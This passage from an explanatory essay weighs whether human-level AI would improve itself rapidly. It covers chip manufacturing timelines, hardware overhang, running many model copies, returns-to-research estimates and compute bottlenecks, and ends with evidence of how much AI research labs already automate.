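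A forecast should give algorithmic progress a range instead of a single value. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for not doing this and correctly guessed that progress would be faster than she assumed. Her 2022 revision didn't fix the problem. It listed about five reasons for an earlier date, but a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

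### What AI systems could do by late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. By May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

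Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have also risen. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The index is useful for comparing models, but no score on it corresponds to human level.

Success half the time is also a low standard for real work. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that models were four years away from completing month-long tasks 80% of the time. Four years is 8.6 doublings, which implies a starting horizon at 80% of about 26 minutes, roughly an eighth of GPT-5's horizon at 50%. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can check. The title of a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, has the same restriction to easily checked software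 engineering (SWE). Its author had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected faster progress.

These results count against predicting what a model can do from its training compute alone. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 2.5 times GPT-4's, according to an AI-written footnote in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*. Over the same period, METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold. Redwood's author thought that OpenAI probably hadn't built GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model, meaning one trained to predict text in a very large collection. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and from test-time compute, which lets it reason at length before answering.

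According to the LessWrong reply, test-time compute is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had said would upset such forecasts. Alexander thinks it was too small to do so. A commenter on the reply took a middle position, arguing that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost free but would soon cost more than hiring people.

All of these techniques need chips, and companies used their fast-growing supply for reinforcement learning, experiments and running models for longer, as well as for pretraining. Moravec's general claim, that AI improves when researchers get faster hardware, has held up better than any particular threshold based on the brain. But the evidence for it is still a correlation, since the money that bought the chips also paid for researchers and data.

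Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French publication Alliancy reported in September 2026. The gains since GPT-4 are strong evidence against the prediction that these models would stall at their 2023 level, but weaker evidence against LeCun's view, because the measured gains are mostly on tasks with easily checked answers, and much of human work isn't like that. If he is right, more hardware will keep making models better at what they already do well, but the date of human-level AI will depend on when somebody finds a different method.

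## Why human-level AI is expected to improve itself quickly

Unlike the machine Good imagined, one that only equals a human engineer adds little to a world that already has millions of them, so the forecast needs another reason to expect fast progress. Its advocates have suggested that the AI might think faster than people, run as many copies at once, have many computers already available to it, or improve the software and chips it runs on.

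### Faster chips and faster thought

In the simplest mechanism, described by Bostrom, the same AI thinks faster on faster chips, without having to do any research itself. After chip speed doubles a few times, the AI becomes a "weak superintelligence", with roughly human abilities but much greater speed. At 18 months per doubling, five doublings would take seven and a half years and make it 32 times as fast, so it could do a year's thinking in about 11 days.

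18 months is too short for today's AI. A language model reads its weights from memory to produce each token, so the speed of a single copy depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which has doubled about every 2.9 years. At that rate, five doublings take 14 or 15 years. Spreading the model over more chips makes it faster, but each added chip helps less than the one before.

Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) therefore separates a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity*, and Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to assume that faster computers mean faster thought. Chess programs give some idea of how little speed can add to ability. Their ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while both computers and algorithms improved exponentially, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

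Faster thinking still has one advantage over more researchers, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example that nobody could invent the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. Adding researchers does little to shorten such a sequence, but a mind that thinks faster can finish the thinking for each step sooner.

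### A series that ends after four years

The speed argument becomes much more dramatic if the AIs also design the chips. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a mailing-list post, announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity", written when he was about 17. A blog post from 2005, *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes its central argument. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, it doubles every two years as they experience time, and each doubling makes them experience more time per calendar year:

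| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Years since the start | Speed of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2× |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4× |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8× |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 1,024× |

The intervals between doublings, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ years and so on, never add up to more than four years, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky combined this with an estimate of the brain's computing power and arrived at 2021.

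Years later, Yudkowsky (2008) set out the argument's assumptions in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Moore's law might depend on calendar time or on the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. He notes that history fits both equally well, because human thought has always run at the same speed. If the law depends on researchers' time, and researchers think faster in proportion to computing speed, then s = eʸ and dy/dt = s, where s is computing speed and y is the time the researchers experience. Computing speed then reaches infinity at a finite date, which Yudkowsky did not believe would happen. The scenario also assumes that the researchers have robots and sensors that speed up as fast as they do, and that chips are nowhere near their physical limits. He called it not the tiniest bit realistic and offered it only to show how strong feedback changes a growth curve.

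The assumption about robots matters most. Suppose part of each two-year doubling is thinking, which speeds up with the chips, and the rest is physical work, which does not:

| Share of the work that is thinking | Ten doublings take | Each doubling eventually takes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.0 years | Almost no time |
| 90% | 5.6 years | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 12 years | 1 year |
| None | 20 years | 2 years |

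If half the work is physical, progress can never be more than twice as fast. Even 10% is enough to keep it from becoming infinitely fast, although a doubling every ten weeks would still be extraordinary.

### How long a new chip takes

Chip manufacturing involves a lot of physical work. In July 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he had said that building a factory takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two.

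Even if AI developed the manufacturing process instantly, TSMC would still need three to five years to make the chips in quantity, so the wait would shrink by less than half. Ramp-up is slow even for a process that works. TSMC's N2 entered volume production in late 2025 but brought in only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Each generation takes five to seven years to arrive, but generations overlap because TSMC works on several processes at once. A14 is due three years after N2, but it switches only 10 to 15% faster at the same power. If every generation gained that much and came three years after the last, transistor speed would double every 15 to 22 years, while the series needs its first doubling in two. Designers can get more from each generation by running more circuits in parallel, and the AI's own designs might do this better than ours.

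A chipmaker can also make more AI chips without building new factories. TSMC, for example, is converting equipment for its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips. But judging by revenue, switching all of TSMC's smartphone wafers to high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, would raise its output of high-performance chips by only about a third. High-performance computing accounted for 66% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones for 22%.

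Yudkowsky answered the objection about slow physical work by arguing that faster equipment becomes a better investment when slow equipment holds everything back. He added that people have had little reason to build very fast equipment while their own thinking was the bottleneck. His evidence was that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the limit, somebody would run them around the clock, as astronomers do with telescopes.

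By that test, though, chipmaking looks more like astronomy, because chip factories run day and night. Yudkowsky also conceded that building new equipment is slow compared with rewriting an algorithm. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He thought an AI would improve its algorithms and spread onto existing computers, and would wait for new factories only if everything else had stalled.

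Yudkowsky also considered how an AI might get faster computers without relying on existing factories. If it could predict protein structures by thought alone, it might soon design molecular machines to build them. DeepMind's AlphaFold went a long way towards solving structure prediction in 2020, but no such machines have followed. That counts against the idea that prediction was the main obstacle, though not conclusively, because Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence carrying out the remaining steps.

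### Whether Moore's law already fed on itself

Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, argued that self-improvement has therefore been happening all along. He said that Intel's chips help people everywhere write software and design components, which Intel then uses.

Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to estimate how strong this feedback was, in which Intel's engineers are given computers from ten years in the past or sealed ones from ten years in the future. He guessed that the doubling time in Moore's law would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, six doublings in chip speed would make progress 64 times as fast.

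He compared the weaker case to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. If the man spends the $500, the bond raises his income only once. For his income to grow exponentially, he has to keep reinvesting the payments.

Jed, a commenter who had worked in process engineering at Intel, told Yudkowsky that he had underestimated how much its engineers depended on computers. They relied on physical simulations of their chips, and more computing power let them cut their safety margins. Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, they could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But he also said that developing a manufacturing process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which faster computers would not speed up, and that the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known Intel depended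 so heavily on physics simulations.

Jed's account supports both sides in part. Computers sped up chip design, but chips also grew hundreds of times more complex, so design cycles stayed about the same length. This feedback may have helped keep Moore's law going without making it accelerate. The economist Robin Hanson had argued more generally in the same discussion that factors that each encourage the next in a loop need not produce accelerating growth.

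Kurzweil's model assumes the opposite. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed multiplied by the resources spent on computing, and speed is proportional to knowledge. If resources grow exponentially, knowledge grows as an exponential of an exponential, so its doubling time keeps shrinking. Price-performance shows no clear sign of this, as estimates of its doubling time since 2006 are no shorter than those from 2001 and 2014.

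Human-level AI would be new in that it could replace the researchers as well as their tools. The record of Moore's law therefore can't rule out a much stronger feedback loop, but it does show that computing power alone doesn't speed up every step of chip progress.

### Running many copies

The cluster that trained a human-level AI could run many copies of it as soon as training ended:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (seconds of training × FLOP/s for each copy)

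For a training run of three months, or about 7.9 million seconds, this gives:

| Training compute | Copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | Copies at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about GPT-4) | 2,500 | 25 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about Grok 4) | 63,000 | 630 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.3 million | 13,000 |

For a language model the size of the network cancels out, because training takes three times as many operations per token as running does:

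copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second for each copy)

The chips used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could run about 57,000 copies of it, each producing 100 tokens a second, roughly 30 times as fast as a person speaks. At the speed of speech, the same chips could in theory run 1.7 million copies.

These figures are upper limits. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, because they spend more time reading from memory. Each copy also needs memory for its task. If generation were a fifth as efficient, 57,000 copies would become 11,000. That would still be a very large research staff, and a company could assemble it in hours. Each new copy starts with everything the first one learned, without the more than twenty years it normally takes to raise and educate a human researcher.

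The main objection is that research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Yudkowsky himself wrote that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred do in a hundred years. He later gave the example of Intel, which could have afforded more researchers, though not easily, but did not hire twice as many to produce new chips twice as fast. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. If output grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, 57,000 copies would produce about 240 times as much as one. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, which would make them poor at checking one another's work.

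The copies need chips for their experiments as well as to run on. A laboratory that used all its chips to run copies would have none left for experiments. If it used half, it could run only half as many copies, and they would all have to share the other half for experiments.

### Hardware overhang

The number of copies depends both on how much computing it took to train the AI and on how long powerful enough hardware existed before the software did. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, contrasted two ways human-level AI might arrive.

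In one scenario, researchers have the right program before any computer is fast enough to run it. When the first AI does run, it uses all of the largest machine. If computing power for the same money doubles every two years, the owner can run two copies after two years and 32 after ten. People would see the change coming and have years to adapt.

In the other scenario, computers become fast enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to program it. Hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, so when somebody finds the program, there is a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power is available than one human-level AI needs.

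| Years the software arrives after the hardware | Copies the same budget can run on the first day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 33,000 |

In this model, the jump is larger if human-level AI arrives long after the hardware. People who find the hardware forecast naive because they think software is the hard part, and who therefore expect human-level AI to come decades after the hardware, should not expect a gentle transition.

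Existing hardware suggests that the overhang could be very large. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 amount to 22 million brain-equivalents. A program that needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match a person could spread as fast as its owner could rent chips. One commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* thought an overhang was a more likely cause of a sudden takeoff than self-improvement. If intelligence doubled daily through better software alone, it would grow by a factor of about 10¹¹⁰ in a year, while an overhang requires only computers that already exist.

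However, overhangs are less likely now than they looked in 2010. In Shulman and Sandberg's second case, hardware improves independently of AI research, which is held up by a missing idea. Since then, companies have bought millions of chips because AI software already works, and they use those chips to train and run the best models they can. The first human-level AI might need a large part of its owner's computing power just to reason at a useful speed, so few copies could run at first. Running more would also mean taking chips away from paying customers. And a company that already controls a tenth of the world's AI chips can expand at most tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, before it needs new ones.

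Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that an AI would improve itself more slowly if it started out on huge amounts of hardware. If it needs that much computing because its algorithms are poor, improving them will bring larger gains. Deliberately building a slow AI on a vast cluster might therefore give people less time to react than they had hoped. He said he was unsure about this, and the outcome depends on how much the algorithms can be improved.

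### Three feedback loops

An AI that works on AI can improve several things, and they respond at very different speeds. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three feedback loops. The delays below follow from TSMC's figures and from the three-month training run used above:

| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
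| Software | Training methods, code and data | Days for changes to code; about three months for a new full-scale model |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | About two years for a design on a new process; five to seven for the process |
| Chip production | The number of factories and the machines in them | Two to three years to build, one to two to ramp up |

The two-year figure for a design is based on TSMC's A14 process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) reports that customers can now start designing chips for the process, and that mass production should follow in the second half of 2028. Even an AI that finished its design in an afternoon would have to wait for production to start. On an existing process the wait is shorter, usually months.

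Production capacity grows slowly even for a well-established process. TSMC has made 3-nanometre chips in volume since late 2022 and is still building factories for them. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that Wei expects one in Tainan to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028.

AI has already contributed to the software and chip-technology loops. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The system made one important routine in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide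 computing resources, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

Gemini models helped to speed up the training of Gemini models, so the loop is real in these cases, but it is weak. Google would need 69 successive improvements of 1% to halve the training time. On the faster estimates, people already halve the compute needed for a given performance every 7.6 to 16 months, so a 1% saving equals about three to seven days of ordinary progress. The loop continues only if the faster training produces a model that finds further savings. These results date from 2025 and come from models much weaker than today's.

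The evidence from chip design is more disputed. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a program to arrange the large blocks of a chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could need months. Google used the program for its AI chips. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that an older optimisation method and commercial software usually did better. The Google researchers replied that the test had skipped the program's preliminary training and used too little computing power. Either way, layout is only one step in producing a chip, and a factory then needs months or years to do its part.

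The prediction that human-level AI will improve itself quickly depends mostly on AI improving its own software. This needs no factories or robots, and one company can do all of it on chips it already owns. The most serious weakness in the prediction is that AI research is partly an experimental science. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the objection that finding better algorithms might require fast-growing computing power, which software can't supply. Unlike a mathematician proving theorems, an AI researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for training runs to finish. The wait may shrink, because better code shortens the runs and researchers can learn a lot from small ones. It's unclear by how much, because some methods work on small models and fail on large ones.

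Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that progress could accelerate even if the software loop stalls. Improvements in chip technology and chip production would start more slowly, but each could eventually drive very fast growth. They think that software, chip technology and chip production together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. An explosion that relied on chip improvements would probably involve many countries and industries, while one based on software could happen inside a single company. There would also be much more warning. If AI took over the development of chip processes in 2030, the first chips from new factories would arrive in quantity between 2033 and 2035, assuming today's construction and ramp-up times.

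## Testing whether the improvement would sustain itself

If AI takes over all the work of improving AI software, each improvement makes the AI researchers more numerous or more capable, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. The forecast's fifth premise, that progress accelerates, holds only if the first effect outweighs the second.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last. This happens when the amount of work done each month grows faster than the amount each improvement requires.

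### The growth model and the threshold at r = 1

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AIs, which write two papers a month. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If instead the next doubling requires only three papers and each later one requires 50% more than the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In this second case, the model's efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

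If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last and there are twice as many AIs to write them, every doubling takes two months. Doublings speed up if the number of papers needed grows by less than that each time, and slow down if it grows by more.

The returns to research, r, put this on a single scale. r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. One doubling of software therefore takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, and each one needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. When AI supplies all the effort, the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so:

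time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This ratio is exactly 1 when r = 1. Above that each doubling takes less time than the last, and below it each takes more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month, as Eth and Davidson do in their own examples:

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take |
|---|---|---|
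| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 6 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 12 weeks |

Progress is fast at first even if it later slows. With r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to a year of progress today, counting better chips and higher spending. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite progress after nine months.

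In reality, r would fall as software approached the best that fixed hardware allows. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or about 20 to 53 doublings, before reaching that limit. Progress could therefore be very large even if r stayed above 1 only temporarily.

Economists usually write the model as an equation for the growth rate of efficiency, A, given research effort, E:

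growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines r as λ ÷ β. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort (E) is proportional to efficiency (A), so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1.

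The value of λ affects the speed of improvement but not the threshold. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's results and wait for one another's discoveries. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling at r = 1.2 takes only 6% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 18 months instead of nine. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argued that such limits could delay a singularity even after research is automated.

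### What Moore's law implies about r

Chips are the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8% a year.

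This implies a high value of r, although it sounds like strong evidence for a fizzle. An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings of research effort, which take about 42 years at 6.8% growth a year. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, and dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counts 25 doublings, which would make r about 6. Eth and Davidson use the cost of computing instead of density and report an r of about 7 for hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they warn that both figures may be somewhat too high.

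Equitable Growth also disputes the word "harder". By its count, chips had become 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. It argues that it is unsurprising for such a doubling to take many more people.

If chips had done all the research on chips, an r of 5 would have made each doubling take 57% as long as the last. Moore's law never accelerated like that, because denser chips did not increase the number of chip designers. High returns to research are therefore not enough for an explosion; the results must also increase research effort.

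The record also suggests that r can fall a long way. TSMC's plans for the rest of this decade imply that density will grow by 6 to 7% a year. If the industry's research effort is still growing by about 7% a year, the ratio of the two growth rates is now close to 1.

Chips are also an unusually favourable case. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. If r were 0.32 and an economy's output supplied all its own research effort, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

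### Estimates for software

Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing how fast the programs improved with how fast the research effort grew:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
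| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish's developers measure how much each improvement raises the program's playing strength. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. The estimate is only about one standard error (0.15) below the threshold.

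For the next four rows, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing in the field. Each estimate therefore comes from a single data point. All four central values are above 1, but not significantly. For computer vision, the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

The last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. Half of a broad set of algorithms had improved by 28% a year or more, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. Headcount may be a poor measure of research effort, and Eth and Davidson advise treating the figure with great caution.

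None of these fields is frontier AI, and some of the estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The argument depends on software improvements that let the same chips run more AI researchers, but the computer vision data measure how much computing it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a program needs.

Eth and Davidson adjust for this by judgement. Better training methods combined with better ways of using a finished model might double r, and the new abilities that better software gives models might double it again. Allowing for both, they arrive at a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because computers were getting faster in all these fields while the software improved, and a software-only explosion would happen without faster computers.

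The range of 0.5 to 2 includes both outcomes. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2, it takes 71% as long. The adjustments behind this range are larger than the gap between the chess and computer vision estimates, so the answer depends more on judgement than on the measurements.

Data from AI companies give a similar result. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use one estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. Staff at the leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have also each grown about threefold a year, so effort and efficiency have grown at the same rate, which gives an r of 1. They also cite a 2026 estimate that puts the improvement at tenfold a year once every kind of software gain is included, which would raise r to 2.1.

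### Whether experiments need more chips

In the model, thinking is the only input to research, but AI companies also need chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training of the models it released. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion.

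How much the shortage matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose wages make up a third of research costs and chips make up two-thirds. A common model of production gives:

research effort = labour^(1/3) × chips^(2/3)

A thousandfold increase in AI labour on the same chips would then make research only ten times as productive. Doubling software efficiency would double the number of AI researchers but raise research effort by just 26%. The threshold for acceleration would rise from r = 1 to r = 3, above most of the estimates for software.

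Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply this model to a leading laboratory. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they estimate that computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, labour 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. These figures give an r of about 0.95. AI labour can supply only a third of the effort, and counting only that share reduces r to about 0.3.

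The same formula gives a different answer if better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles, and the threshold returns to r = 1. Most of the disagreement about computing power is over whether experiments will need less of it as software improves. Epoch AI, which found fairly high returns to software research, warned that its model would overstate the case for an explosion if the computing power needed per experiment did not fall much.

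Eth and Davidson expect experiments to need less computing power over time. They argue that if a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. They also expect researchers to learn more from small experiments, because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And AI researchers with plenty of time to think could choose their experiments better, remove bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the result was clear.

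The main difficulty with this reply is that some methods help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining methods improve by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scales. Small experiments could therefore miss much of the progress. In an extreme case, new methods stop helping once they need more computing power than is available for training, and an AI that invented better methods would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

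Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how readily companies can replace one with the other. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could compensate with more labour. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave an elasticity near zero, meaning that the two inputs have to grow together and extra labour alone achieves little.

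Two reasonable models of the same industry thus produced opposite results. Whitfill and Wu also had poor data on wages and on computing power for research. The second model seems closer to how laboratories work, since experiments have to grow along with the large AI models they inform. But companies choose the size of their experiments while the supply of chips is growing, and they might choose differently if it stopped.

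A better test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which companies ask their managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

### Delays and missing skills

Training each new generation takes months, which also limits how short the doublings can get. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. They expect the training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

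Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much a delay can slow a self-sustaining reaction. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But it depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared only after a delay, so its intensity doubled every two minutes. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the intensity every tenth of a second.

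AI may also remain unable to do some research tasks, which would limit progress as slow physical work does in chipmaking. If people still had to do 10% of research tasks, research could go at most ten times as fast. That would be a large one-time gain, but no feedback loop would follow until AI could do the remaining tasks. Cunningham and colleagues say one skill AI might lack is research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

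They also describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some parts of the software. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power one process needs but can't improve the other, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. A low ceiling on efficiency gains has the same effect. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

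An early acceleration is most likely in work where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. It could therefore be real but end once the easily checked improvements run out. It could also be narrow, with AI rapidly getting better at improving algorithms while its other abilities and the economy advance at their usual pace.

### Growth without an explosion

The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, accepts that AI may help to build better AI but doubts that this leads to an intelligence explosion. He notes that his savings account grows exponentially at 1% interest without making him unimaginably rich. Computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold, but the benefits to health and happiness have been gradual.

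His main evidence is that chess ratings have risen in a nearly straight line. If designing AI is like playing chess, each doubling of a machine's intelligence would add only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. Intelligence would then grow in proportion to T × log T over a time T, barely faster than linear growth.

Felten's straight line and Epoch AI's chess estimate of 0.83 describe the same kind of progress on different scales. A chess rating measures the odds of winning, so a program that gains 100 points beats its older version about 64% of the time, however strong both are. Epoch AI instead asked how much computing power each gain was worth, and on that scale chess programs improved exponentially. Neither scale measures how much more research a better AI would do. Felten is right that an explosion isn't guaranteed, but we can't conclude from chess that research has the same diminishing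 returns as ratings.

Yudkowsky considers a similar view, in which a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one because the easy discoveries are gone. He also describes a middle position that he attributes roughly to Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the attribution. On this view, any one AI is a small part of a world economy that already contains billions of intelligent people, and AI would raise the growth rate gradually as it became cheaper and took over more of the work. Even so, Hanson expected the economy eventually to double in anywhere from a month to a year.

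Yudkowsky replies that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers made people richer and better informed but did not make their neurons faster or improve the way their brains learn. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so past steady growth may be a poor guide. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on economic history, but it does not provide a value for r.

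The middle position also has a mathematical basis, because economic loops drive progress alongside the software loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is greater than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would die out alone, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would raise the total to 1.1, enough to sustain it. Such growth would require new factories and data centres, which take time to build, and local opposition could slow it further. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

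### How much research AI does already

By late 2026, AI companies had begun to measure how much of their research AI does, so forecasters no longer had to rely on analogies alone. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure.

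In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported the same month that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

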